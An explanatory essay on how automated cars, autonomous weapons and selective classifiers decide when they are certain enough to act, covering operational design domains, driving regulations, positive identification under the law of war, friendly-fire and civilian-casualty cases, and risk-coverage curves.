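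A car that loses detection range can often comply by slowing down instead of asking the driver to take over. According to a 2021 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the group preparing the rules for higher speeds worked on detection ranges together with strategies for adapting speed when range or braking is impaired. The detection range must also allow for sensor wear over the vehicle's life, so a sensor that reaches 150 metres only when new does not qualify for 130 km/h. The car must also check its detection range continuously.

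The stopping areas listed in the regulation range from the hard shoulder to the car's own lane, so a car can reach a mitigated risk condition while still in the way of traffic.

### Shrinking the domain after a fault

The manufacturer declares an operational design domain (ODD) for a car in working order. If a sensor fails, the ODD may still permit driving in conditions the car can no longer handle, but the car may not need to stop at once. In the University of Waterloo thesis *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) proposed that the car should keep a working copy of its ODD and restrict that copy to match the car's remaining capabilities.

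*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which *health monitors* watch the car's components. A manager uses their reports to work out the current *restricted operational domain*, and another monitor checks whether the car is inside it. A supervisor then chooses the mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

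Take a car with a front radar that reaches 160 metres and a camera that reaches 100 metres by day but only 50 metres on an unlit road at night. If the engineers use the speeds and ranges in Regulation No. 157 and assume that the camera is too unreliable in heavy rain, the domain might shrink as follows:

| Conditions | Top speed with both sensors | Top speed without the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 130 km/h | 100 km/h |
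| Dry, unlit road at night | 130 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Heavy rain | 80 km/h | Outside the domain |

The radar fails on a dry afternoon while the car is travelling at 120 km/h. A health monitor detects that the radar has stopped sending data, and the manager switches to the limits in the right-hand column. The second monitor detects that the car is above its new limit of 100 km/h, so the supervisor slows it to that speed and continues the journey. If heavy rain starts, the car has to hand over or stop, even though its original ODD allows rain. At dusk it could continue at 60 km/h, but driving that slowly on a motorway may be a hazard, so the supervisor should probably leave at the last exit before dark.

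Under a fixed ODD, the car could only have stopped on the hard shoulder in good weather or carried on into the night at 130 km/h. The restricted domain avoids both, but someone has to work out the right-hand column in advance and test it. A car with six sensors that can fail separately has 63 combinations of failures, each of which could need its own column.

Designers can prepare a few degraded modes. In its *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA expects a system to have several operational design domains, each paired with a *minimum equipment list* of the subsystems that must be free of faults. The car would then only need to find a mode whose list it still satisfies. It would lose some capability that a finer restriction could have kept, but there would be few enough modes for engineers to test them all.

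Colwell built a working version to show that the idea is viable. Nolte and colleagues note that Colwell left for future work how the monitoring results should be used in the car's ordinary driving decisions. They add that such decisions can take seconds, while some faults need a much faster response. In their view, a car needs to adapt its plans to its remaining capabilities and may also need a separate backup that can act immediately.

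This design depends on the health monitors. A radar that stops sending data is easy to detect. A radar that a minor bump has turned two degrees to one side is harder to detect, because it still sends plausible data, but it places a car 100 metres ahead about 3.5 metres from its true position, roughly the width of a lane. Unless a monitor compares the radar with another sensor, the system won't narrow its operational design domain.

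### Rules for systems that do all the driving

The European Union adopted binding rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain, and the system must recognise them, detect when a condition no longer holds and anticipate when the vehicle will leave the domain. The conditions it must recognise include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light intensity, lane markings and road type. At the boundary, the vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

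Separate clauses cover faults. The system must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still do the whole driving task. If it cannot, it must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the fault does not significantly compromise its performance, it need only "respond safely", which allows a restricted domain of the kind Colwell proposed.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted two matching texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above that can do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and members of the European Union. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.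 NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, adds that a country that finds it cannot incorporate the template is to explain why in writing.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that it would take effect within about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. China published its own mandatory standard, also on 30 July, according to GlobalAutoRegs. From July 2027, new Level 3 models in China must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person fails to take over, and must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

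Regulation No. 157 pairs speeds with detection ranges, but the new texts rely less on fixed figures. In UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafting group's co-chair explains that they depend more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Here, the system must meet the standard of a competent and careful human driver. The speed allowed for a car with a detection range of 90 metres therefore depends largely on a claim that the manufacturer defends and an authority reviews. This approach can accommodate very different sensors, but it makes the limit harder for an outsider to check.

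If a car leaves its operational design domain and nobody takes over, it must try to reach a mitigated risk condition. The rules distinguish features that rely on a *fallback user*, who must be ready to take over, from features that do not. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, interprets the relevant clause as requiring both kinds to aim for a stop in a safe and lawful place after an exit, and corrects a suggestion that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a late amendment to the global regulation, adds "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and a deceleration of 4 m/s² to a table in an annex.

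In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They don't want an early warning to the driver to count as the start, and they want the car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains for a handover. A British paper from the same month lists faults, collisions, remote shutdown, ODD exits and failed handovers as reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition, but treats the definition of that condition as still open.

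According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, because the regulation does not define an unsafe place. If regulators accept this interpretation, the reports will miss many of the cases that would show whether stopping was safer than carrying on.

An official guidance document is meant to clear up such points without adding obligations. Regulators submitted a version on 13 November 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed revision, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions under which a *feature* is designed to operate. In the passage on driving outside the ODD, it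 replaces "The ADS", meaning the whole automated driving system, with "An ADS feature". A car with one feature for motorways and another for parking therefore has two ODDs and must determine which one applies.

### What a declared domain promises

Once an authority has approved a system, buyers and regulators can use its declared operational design domain (ODD) to see the conditions in which the manufacturer has argued, with evidence, that the system drives acceptably. The manufacturer has also accepted a duty to make the car respond when those conditions end. This is useful because people can do much of the checking before the car is sold, when they don't have to decide within a second.

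But the evidence covers the domain as a whole, so it can hide a small, dangerous part of it. Suppose a car misses one obstacle in 100,000 across the domain, but one in ten at a particular bend on sunny evenings. If one obstacle in a million appears there in those conditions, those misses make up only 1% of all the car's misses. Tests that estimate the overall rate would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

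Conditions also change the risk well inside the boundary of an operational design domain (ODD). Fraunhofer's *Safety implications of transitioning through operational design domains* gives the example of a German rule of thumb that the following distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. Human drivers drop further back when it rains, while an automated car keeps to whatever distance its safety model prescribes. Even if the ODD includes rain, how far back the car should stay depends on how hard it is raining and how well the car can see and brake, which only live monitoring can establish.

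### Low sun at one bend

An operational design domain (ODD) that specifies only time of day and general light intensity cannot distinguish a car driving into the sun from one driving away from it. For example, a motorway might run north and then curve west for 300 metres. On clear evenings, the sun sits directly above the road in the curve and blinds the camera, even though the road type, the weather and the time of day are all within the ODD.

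The manufacturer could add the missing attribute. A car can calculate the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, so a rule might exclude driving within 20 degrees of the sun's direction when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon. At 50 degrees north, around the equinoxes, the sun takes about an hour to sink those last 10 degrees, so the rule would exclude driving in that direction on every road for about an hour each evening, even when clouds or a hill hid the sun. Excluding only the one bend would restrict driving much less, but someone would have to know about the bend first.

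Handing control to the driver would not help much either. At 100 km/h the car is through the curve in 11 seconds, barely longer than the minimum time for a handover, and the driver would be looking into the same sun. It is better for the car to measure how much detection range it has lost and restrict what it may do within the ODD accordingly. If its forward detection range falls to 46 metres, it may travel at 60 km/h under Regulation No. 157. If a radar unaffected by sunlight can still reliably recognise obstacles at 90 metres, it may continue at 100 km/h. Ideally, the car would slow down before the curve, since hard braking in the curve could surprise a following driver who is also dazzled.

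### Ice that the car cannot measure

An ODD can contain a clear condition that the car cannot check, such as "no ice on the road". No sensor on an ordinary car reliably measures the grip of the road 100 metres ahead. The thermometer measures air temperature, and the car can detect low grip through its wheels only when they start to slip. A car travelling at 100 km/h needs 77 metres to stop once the brakes take effect if it decelerates at 5 m/s², but 386 metres at 1 m/s², which is plausible on ice.

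The European rules require the system to recognise its ODD conditions, so a manufacturer cannot specify an ice-free road if the car cannot detect ice. The manufacturer could instead specify something measurable, such as an air temperature above 4 °C. Suppose the air is colder than that for 20% of driving hours and the road is icy in one in fifty of those hours. The system would then be unavailable for 20% of driving hours to avoid ice that is present for 0.4% of them, and it could still encounter a frozen bridge on a slightly warmer night.

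Roadside weather stations or reports from other cars could help a car determine whether it is inside its operational design domain. The car would then depend on a data connection, which may be why ISO 34503 treats connectivity as an environmental condition. If the connection fails, the car can no longer determine this, and the cautious response is to treat the uncertain condition as unmet.

Another option is to include possible ice in the ODD and have the car drive slowly enough to stop on it. With half a second to react and braking of 1 m/s², a car with a sensing range of 150 metres could travel at about 60 km/h. The ODD would then depend on recognising the much wider range of conditions in which ice might form, rather than on detecting the ice itself. This is usually the safer way to define a domain, though a slow car on a busy motorway is also a hazard.

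### Driver assistance without a firm boundary

Many cars on sale steer and brake by themselves while the driver remains responsible, and some of their makers declare no strict ODD. Whether such a system has an ODD depends on the definition. SAE's definition applies to any driving automation system, so the system must have an ODD even if its makers never published the conditions they designed it for. Regulation No. 157 defines the term more narrowly. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French transport ministry document, quotes the regulation's definition, which covers conditions in which the lane keeping system operates "without any intervention by the driver". Under that definition, an assistance system that needs constant supervision has no ODD.

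UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance separately. The text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, leaves responsibility with the driver, whose continued involvement is supposed to make up for what the system cannot do. It also states that drivers may rely on the system too much, and that this danger grows as the system improves.

Makers have a reasonable case for avoiding a hard boundary. If an assistance system switched off at every faded marking or patch of glare, the driver would have to take back the steering repeatedly and at short notice. A system that keeps helping, even imperfectly, may be safer so long as the driver is watching. On this view, the driver decides when conditions are too poor for the system.

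A driver can see fog but not how well the software is detecting the road through it. The driver may see the road clearly while dirt covers the camera, or see a lane marking that the software has lost. The dashboard is an unreliable guide, as Yang and colleagues found for lane keeping displays. American regulators have investigated Tesla's driver assistance after crashes in poor visibility, where this difference matters most. Without a declared boundary, a regulator has no agreed limit for judging whether the system should have been on, and has to argue from the crash itself.

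## Positive identification before the use of force

A driver who notices that an assistance system has misread the road may still have time to take over, but a crew usually cannot correct the mistake after firing a missile at the wrong aircraft. Armed forces therefore set conditions that must be met before firing. *Rules of engagement*, the orders that tell a force when, where and against whom it may fight, may be stricter than the law of war but not looser. Many require *positive identification* (PID), meaning that someone must be reasonably certain what a target is before anyone attacks it.

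Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, quotes NATO's official definition of positive identification (PID) as a recognition, derived from observing and analysing a target's characteristics, that gives "reasonable certainty that a functionally and geospatially defined entity is a valid military objective". The entity is a particular thing with a specific location and role, such as a truck carrying rockets behind a certain farmhouse. A crew that is sure only that it sees a truck does not have PID. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, PID is the last check before the attack, and crews make it by eye, by analysing electronic signals or by querying a transponder.

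The definition sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable certainty". Sari treats such standards as policies that help forces obey the law, rather than as evidence of a legal threshold. PID can also fall short of what the law requires. Sari cites the legal scholar Ekelhof, who observes that a crew can sometimes formally establish PID from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target.

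### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

Air defence crews work under standing orders that set how much identification they need. The American joint doctrine *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines three:

| Order | What the crew may fire at | An aircraft it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile | May not fire |
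| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order | May not fire |

Suppose a battery's radar picks up an aircraft that does not answer a coded radio query. Friendly military aircraft carry transponders that reply to these *identification friend or foe* (IFF) queries, so an aircraft that doesn't reply might be an enemy, an airliner or a friend with a broken transponder. Under weapons free, the crew may shoot. Under weapons tight, the crew needs further evidence that the aircraft is hostile, such as the signature of an enemy radar. Under weapons hold, the crew may not shoot even at a known enemy aircraft unless that aircraft attacks or a superior orders it.

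The sensors and the evidence are the same in all three cases. The commander changes the threshold for firing, usually according to how many friendly aircraft are nearby and how dangerous it would be to wait. Weapons free makes the crew less likely to let an attacker through but more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft, so it suits areas that friendly and civilian aircraft avoid.

Every weapons control order allows a crew to fire in self-defence. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar may fire without any other evidence that the target is hostile. Weapons tight therefore doesn't protect a friendly pilot whose aircraft the crew mistakes for such a missile.

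### The law on doubt

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a *military objective*, meaning roughly a person or object they may lawfully attack. The United States has not joined the protocol but generally accepts the relevant provisions as customary law, as Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*.

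Two other articles say what an attacker must do when in doubt. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. If there is doubt whether a house, a school, a place of worship or another normally civilian object is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. The attacker therefore needs evidence before firing, whereas weapons free allows firing unless evidence rules the target out. A commander who orders weapons free still has to obey the law, which is another reason to keep airliners well away.

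"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. According to Sari, a commander may consider the danger to troops who would have to gather more information, other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft, and which weapons are available. Governments negotiating the protocol rejected as unrealistic a draft that would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military. The duty concerns the effort attackers make, so a force can kill civilians by mistake without breaking it.

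The treaty does not specify how much doubt should stop an attack. Sari's survey of official positions found a wide spread:

| Source | Certainty or doubt |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the protocol | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not to be a lawful target |
| United Kingdom | A civilian gets the benefit only of "substantial doubt" |
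| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond mere speculation |

Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a probability (above 0.5). A crew that is 60% sure of its target would meet Norway's standard but would hardly have the certainty France requires. Allies who share a radar picture may therefore disagree about whether they are allowed to fire.

### A standard that moves with the circumstances

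Schmitt and Schauss consider it a mistake to look for a single level of certainty. Both taught at the US Naval War College, and Schauss was a US Army lawyer. They argue that attackers have always struck some targets while in some doubt, so a rule forbidding all doubt would contradict how states have behaved for as long as the principle of distinguishing civilians from combatants has existed. They want commanders to decide how much certainty they need based on the situation. Sari, who shares this view, summarises it as saying that the certainty required depends on the military advantage of the attack and the risk that misidentification poses.

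One of their examples is a person digging a hole beside a road, who may or may not be planting a bomb. If a convoy will pass in two minutes and cannot be reached by radio, waiting could lead to many deaths, and a commander might act on less certainty than usual. If the road is closed and a drone can watch for another hour, waiting adds almost no risk and will probably show what the person is doing. It would be odd to require the same certainty in both cases.

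The reasoning resembles that behind robot thresholds based on how harmful each error would be, except that the value of stopping the target replaces the harm of a needless wait. Schmitt and Schauss write their approach as formulae but warn against applying them mechanically. They don't specify how much certainty is enough, leaving that to the reasonable commander.

The treaty's wording is an obstacle for supporters of a moving standard, which requires less certainty when the target is more important. The articles on doubt don't mention military advantage, which belongs to the separate rule of *proportionality*. That rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the advantage. If a target's importance also lowers the certainty required, it counts twice. A moving standard would also give a farmer clearing a drain less protection when a convoy is near, though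 he is just as innocent. Supporters can reply that the people in the convoy could also be killed, and that most lawyers regard the strict alternative, in which even slight doubt holds up an attack, as unworkable.

A standard that varies with the circumstances is also hard to teach and to review. Some delegates at the conference that drafted the protocol wanted a clearer presumption that an ordinary soldier could understand. An investigator can check an attack against a fixed rule, but it is difficult to show that a commander weighed advantage against risk unreasonably.

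The difficulty grows when a machine does the identifying, because somebody has to set the required level of certainty as a number before launch. That number stays at the value that suited conditions at launch, even though the standard should vary with the situation. The weapon could instead be programmed to adjust the number as the situation changes, but that is very close to the mechanical calculation that Schmitt and Schauss warn against. A fixed minimum, with room to demand more certainty when there is time, would partly answer the objection and give engineers a rule they could test.

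### The four elements of verification

Whatever level of certainty the law requires, someone has to establish it. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements:

1. *Information gathering*: collecting evidence about the target and its surroundings.
2. *Reliability assessment*: judging how far that evidence deserves trust.
3. *Legal characterisation*: deciding whether something of this kind, in this situation, is a military objective.
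4. *Individuation*: confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one to which the evidence and the legal decision apply.

Sari uses the example of a mobile rocket launcher to show the difference between the legal decision and individuation. Even when lawyers agree that such launchers are military objectives, it may still be unclear whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

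NATO spreads these elements over a process that can last weeks. Analysts find possible targets and assemble a folder on each one. The intelligence in the folder then goes through a separate quality check, and a headquarters decides whether the target as described is lawful. Individuation comes last, during positive identification (PID), when the crew has to connect that description to something real.

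Assessing how reliable information is matters most for a gate, and official manuals treat this as a separate task from collecting the information. The American manual's first listed precaution is to review the accuracy and reliability of the information behind a target. The Danish manual requires several types of information, preferably independent of one another, which guards against the problem of the delivery robot that takes a second picture through the same dirty lens.

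The duty also continues until the attack begins. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters, which stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere, even though the building may look the same from the air.

To work out which elements a machine can perform, Sari uses two model cases based on Israeli weapons. One is the Harpy, which circles over an area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives at the radar if they match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack. People decide beforehand that such radars are lawful targets and set how close a match has to be. The Harpy gathers some of the information, assesses its reliability and singles out the target, but its task is narrow because the emission it detects is what defines the target category.

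The other model is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises types of target with a camera and a learned model. Sari imagines sending such a weapon to search an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, rank what it finds and attack. The weapon must rely on *proxy features*, such as outlines, that stand in for whatever makes the target lawful. A burnt-out gun has much the same outline as a working one, so the weapon can give a high match score to the wrong target. It must also keep track of the right object between detection and impact.

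Sari also warns that when a learning weapon adjusts its own target profiles or the certainty it requires, it is no longer clear whether the weapon is applying a legal decision that people made or making a new one.

### When a weapon cannot keep within its limits

American policy makes some of this a design requirement. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

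A loitering munition might have orders to search a valley for thirty minutes. If jamming blocks its satellite navigation and it can no longer determine whether it is still over the valley, the directive requires it to break off or request input from its operator. If the jamming has also cut the radio link, it can only break off.

The clause applies when the weapon cannot respect a constraint, but a munition with a fogged camera can still stay within its assigned valley and thirty-minute limit. The clause restricts a weapon with unreliable perception only if the commander's constraints include a minimum certainty of identification, and only if the weapon's certainty score falls below that minimum when its camera fogs. An overconfident weapon would keep operating because its score would stay too high.

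Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A later version needs new approval if its operating environment or set of targets is substantially different. This requirement partly serves the same purpose as an operational design domain for cars. But the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Many air-defence batteries would be exempt.

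The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. However, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

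The directive may have changed since January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The deadline was 3 September. Sari's paper, from August or later, still cites the January 2023 version, so the rule on breaking off or asking is certain only for that version.

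Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste and, in a letter to the defence secretary, asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego credits the 2023 text with keeping such weapons within geographic limits, letting people stop them and making them suitably robust against manipulation.

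CSIS favours a revision, but for a different reason. The directive does not cover non-weapon systems, and people usually read it as a rule about drones and munitions. CSIS wants it to cover the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns them to weapons, because errors in that software can determine who dies. If a commander approves a faulty target list drawn up by software, a flawless gate on the missile will only make it more likely to hit the wrong place.

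### Whether a person must judge each target

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, that people must make the legal decisions, because the law of war presupposes human judgement in context and nobody can delegate this judgement to a machine. Since users of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, they must assess in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active.

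Such an assessment is possible only if very little can vary. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, as well as those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on target type, area and duration, a ban on use where civilians or civilian objects are present, and effective human supervision. These limits resemble a very narrow operational design domain.

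Sari argues instead that the duty of verification concerns the specific object the weapon will hit, which nobody can verify until the weapon has found it. Users therefore cannot fulfil the whole duty at launch, and the machine necessarily performs part of it, at least deciding that this object belongs to the approved category. The legal scholar Boothby, whom Sari cites, goes further and argues that the weapon itself has to make the determinations the law requires where no human has been able to ensure compliance beforehand. Elsewhere, though, Boothby doubts that autonomous weapons will be able to do this lawfully in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

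In practice the two sides are closer than their principles suggest. Sari accepts that current AI cannot judge proportionality, and one solution the paper proposes is to program the weapon to break off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Like the ICRC's limits, this would keep autonomous weapons mostly away from civilians. But Sari's rule depends on the weapon detecting civilians, while the ICRC's depends on a commander knowing beforehand that none will be there. A weapon with poor perception is therefore safer under the ICRC's rule, although neither rule helps if civilians arrive unnoticed.

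Governments have not settled the argument. A UN group of experts has been drafting a text. Its June 2026 version requires human judgement and control, though these need not be constant or direct. Sari complains that the draft leaves open which tasks a weapon may perform. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The experts have two years to write them. Governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones.

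### Two aircraft taken for missiles

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence summarised its inquiry in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight path and because it did not answer identification friend or foe (IFF) queries. The computer's criteria for classifying these missiles were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed.

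The lack of an IFF reply was weaker evidence that the aircraft was hostile than it seemed. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes it needed. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

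On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile. *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board's review for the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed poorly, as in many earlier exercises, and that the Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but during the war the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

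With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very good classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms for nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew trained for massed missile attacks would expect almost every alarm to be real.

Both shootdowns involved confident but wrong identifications. In the Tornado's case, the battery's crew acted on a firm classification that rested partly on an IFF check that was hardly working. Exercises had shown for years that IFF was unreliable, but no rule restricted what a battery was allowed to do when its IFF was incomplete. Of Sari's four elements, reliability assessment was the weakest. Requiring a higher confidence score would not obviously have helped, because the jet met the computer's criteria.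 A rule against treating a missing IFF reply as grounds to fire while the battery lacked codes might have helped, though it would also have exposed the crew to any real missile.

### The wrong white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and intelligence warned of another attack involving a white Corolla. Drones spent about eight hours following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation.

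Kenneth McKenzie, the general in charge of American forces in the region, told reporters in September 2021 that the strike had met the standard of reasonable certainty, and that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher one. In November, the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reported that the investigation had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution combined with confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Analysts had read ordinary stops and luggage as preparations for an attack. Video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time.

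Here too, the identification was confident but wrong. The drones' cameras worked well and kept the same car in view for most of a day. But it was the wrong Corolla, in a city with many of them, and Said noted that the analysts never found the car that the intelligence described. Individuation had failed at the start, and careful tracking then preserved the mistake. A monitor that measured image quality or the continuity of the track would have reported no problem.

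The hours of watching probably made matters worse. The analysts were already suspicious, so each stop seemed to confirm their suspicion, and the observations were far from independent. Said recommended a *red team*, a group assigned to argue against the prevailing interpretation. A red team tests the inference drawn from the sensor data without adding sensors.

Kabul is also a hard case for a standard of certainty that varies with the circumstances. The threat to the airport was serious and time was short, which could, by Schmitt and Schauss's reasoning, justify acting on less certainty. But those pressures also made people more likely to misread what they saw. Lowering the standard in urgent situations will therefore often mean lowering it when people's judgement is least reliable.

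### Minab and the age of the file

In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that American forces were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, and that the company maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault.

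Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) that chief executive Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Amodei also said a human makes the final decision.

Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside can tell whether the people involved in the Minab strike ignored doubts about the target or were confident and wrong. Press reports contain support for both accounts. If someone warned that the target was doubtful and others went ahead, the identification check had a warning to work with, but people overrode it. If the file described a military site and nobody questioned it, everyone involved may have been confident. Both could be true of different people in the same chain of command, in which case the doubt never reached whoever approved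 the strike.

If the intelligence was indeed out of date, better live sensors would not necessarily have prevented the strike. A missile or drone can check whether the building below matches the coordinates and image in its file. That check can succeed perfectly after the building has changed its use, because walls and roofs stay where they are. The chance that the target is right is the product of two probabilities:

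P(right target) = P(the building matches the file) × P(the file is still true).

Suppose the match is 99% certain and the file was correct when analysts wrote it, but each month there is a 1% chance that the site stops being a military objective (both figures are invented). After five years, the probability that the file is still correct is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and the probability that the target is right is about 54%. A gate that checks only the match would still show 99%. A sharper camera could raise that figure slightly, but it wouldn't make the file more likely to be correct.

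A gate can account for a file's age if every file carries the date on which someone last confirmed the target's use. With the same figures and a required certainty of 95%, a file would expire after about four months, and analysts would have to confirm the target's use again before anyone could attack. The real rate at which sites change use is hard to estimate and differs between, say, a missile silo and an office block, so planners would need separate limits for different kinds of site.

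Live sensors can help if they are used to search for signs of civilian use as well as to match the target. This search might detect a playground or children arriving in the morning, which a check for a match alone would miss. It can also fail, since a school looks much like other buildings at night or during holidays. An expired target file should therefore not be renewed just because no children appear on the video.

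## Selective prediction and its guarantees

A required certainty of 95% is useful only if somebody can check how often a system is wrong when its gate lets it act. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as *selective prediction*. A selective predictor consists of a model and a rule for when the model answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) represents it as a pair (f, g), where f(x) is the model's answer to case x and g(x) is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Usually g(x) is 1 when a confidence score reaches a threshold.

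Coverage and selective risk then have exact formulas:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over cases, y is the truth, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Dividing by coverage prevents a system from looking safe merely because it seldom acts. If a robot acts on half of its cases and is wrong in 4% of all cases, its selective risk is 8%.

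### Ten readings and a risk-coverage curve

Suppose a hospital robot reads ten corridors and a person checks each reading afterwards. The table sorts the readings from highest to lowest confidence. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the robot acts on that reading and all those above it.

| Confidence | Reading | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
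|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.60 | Right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

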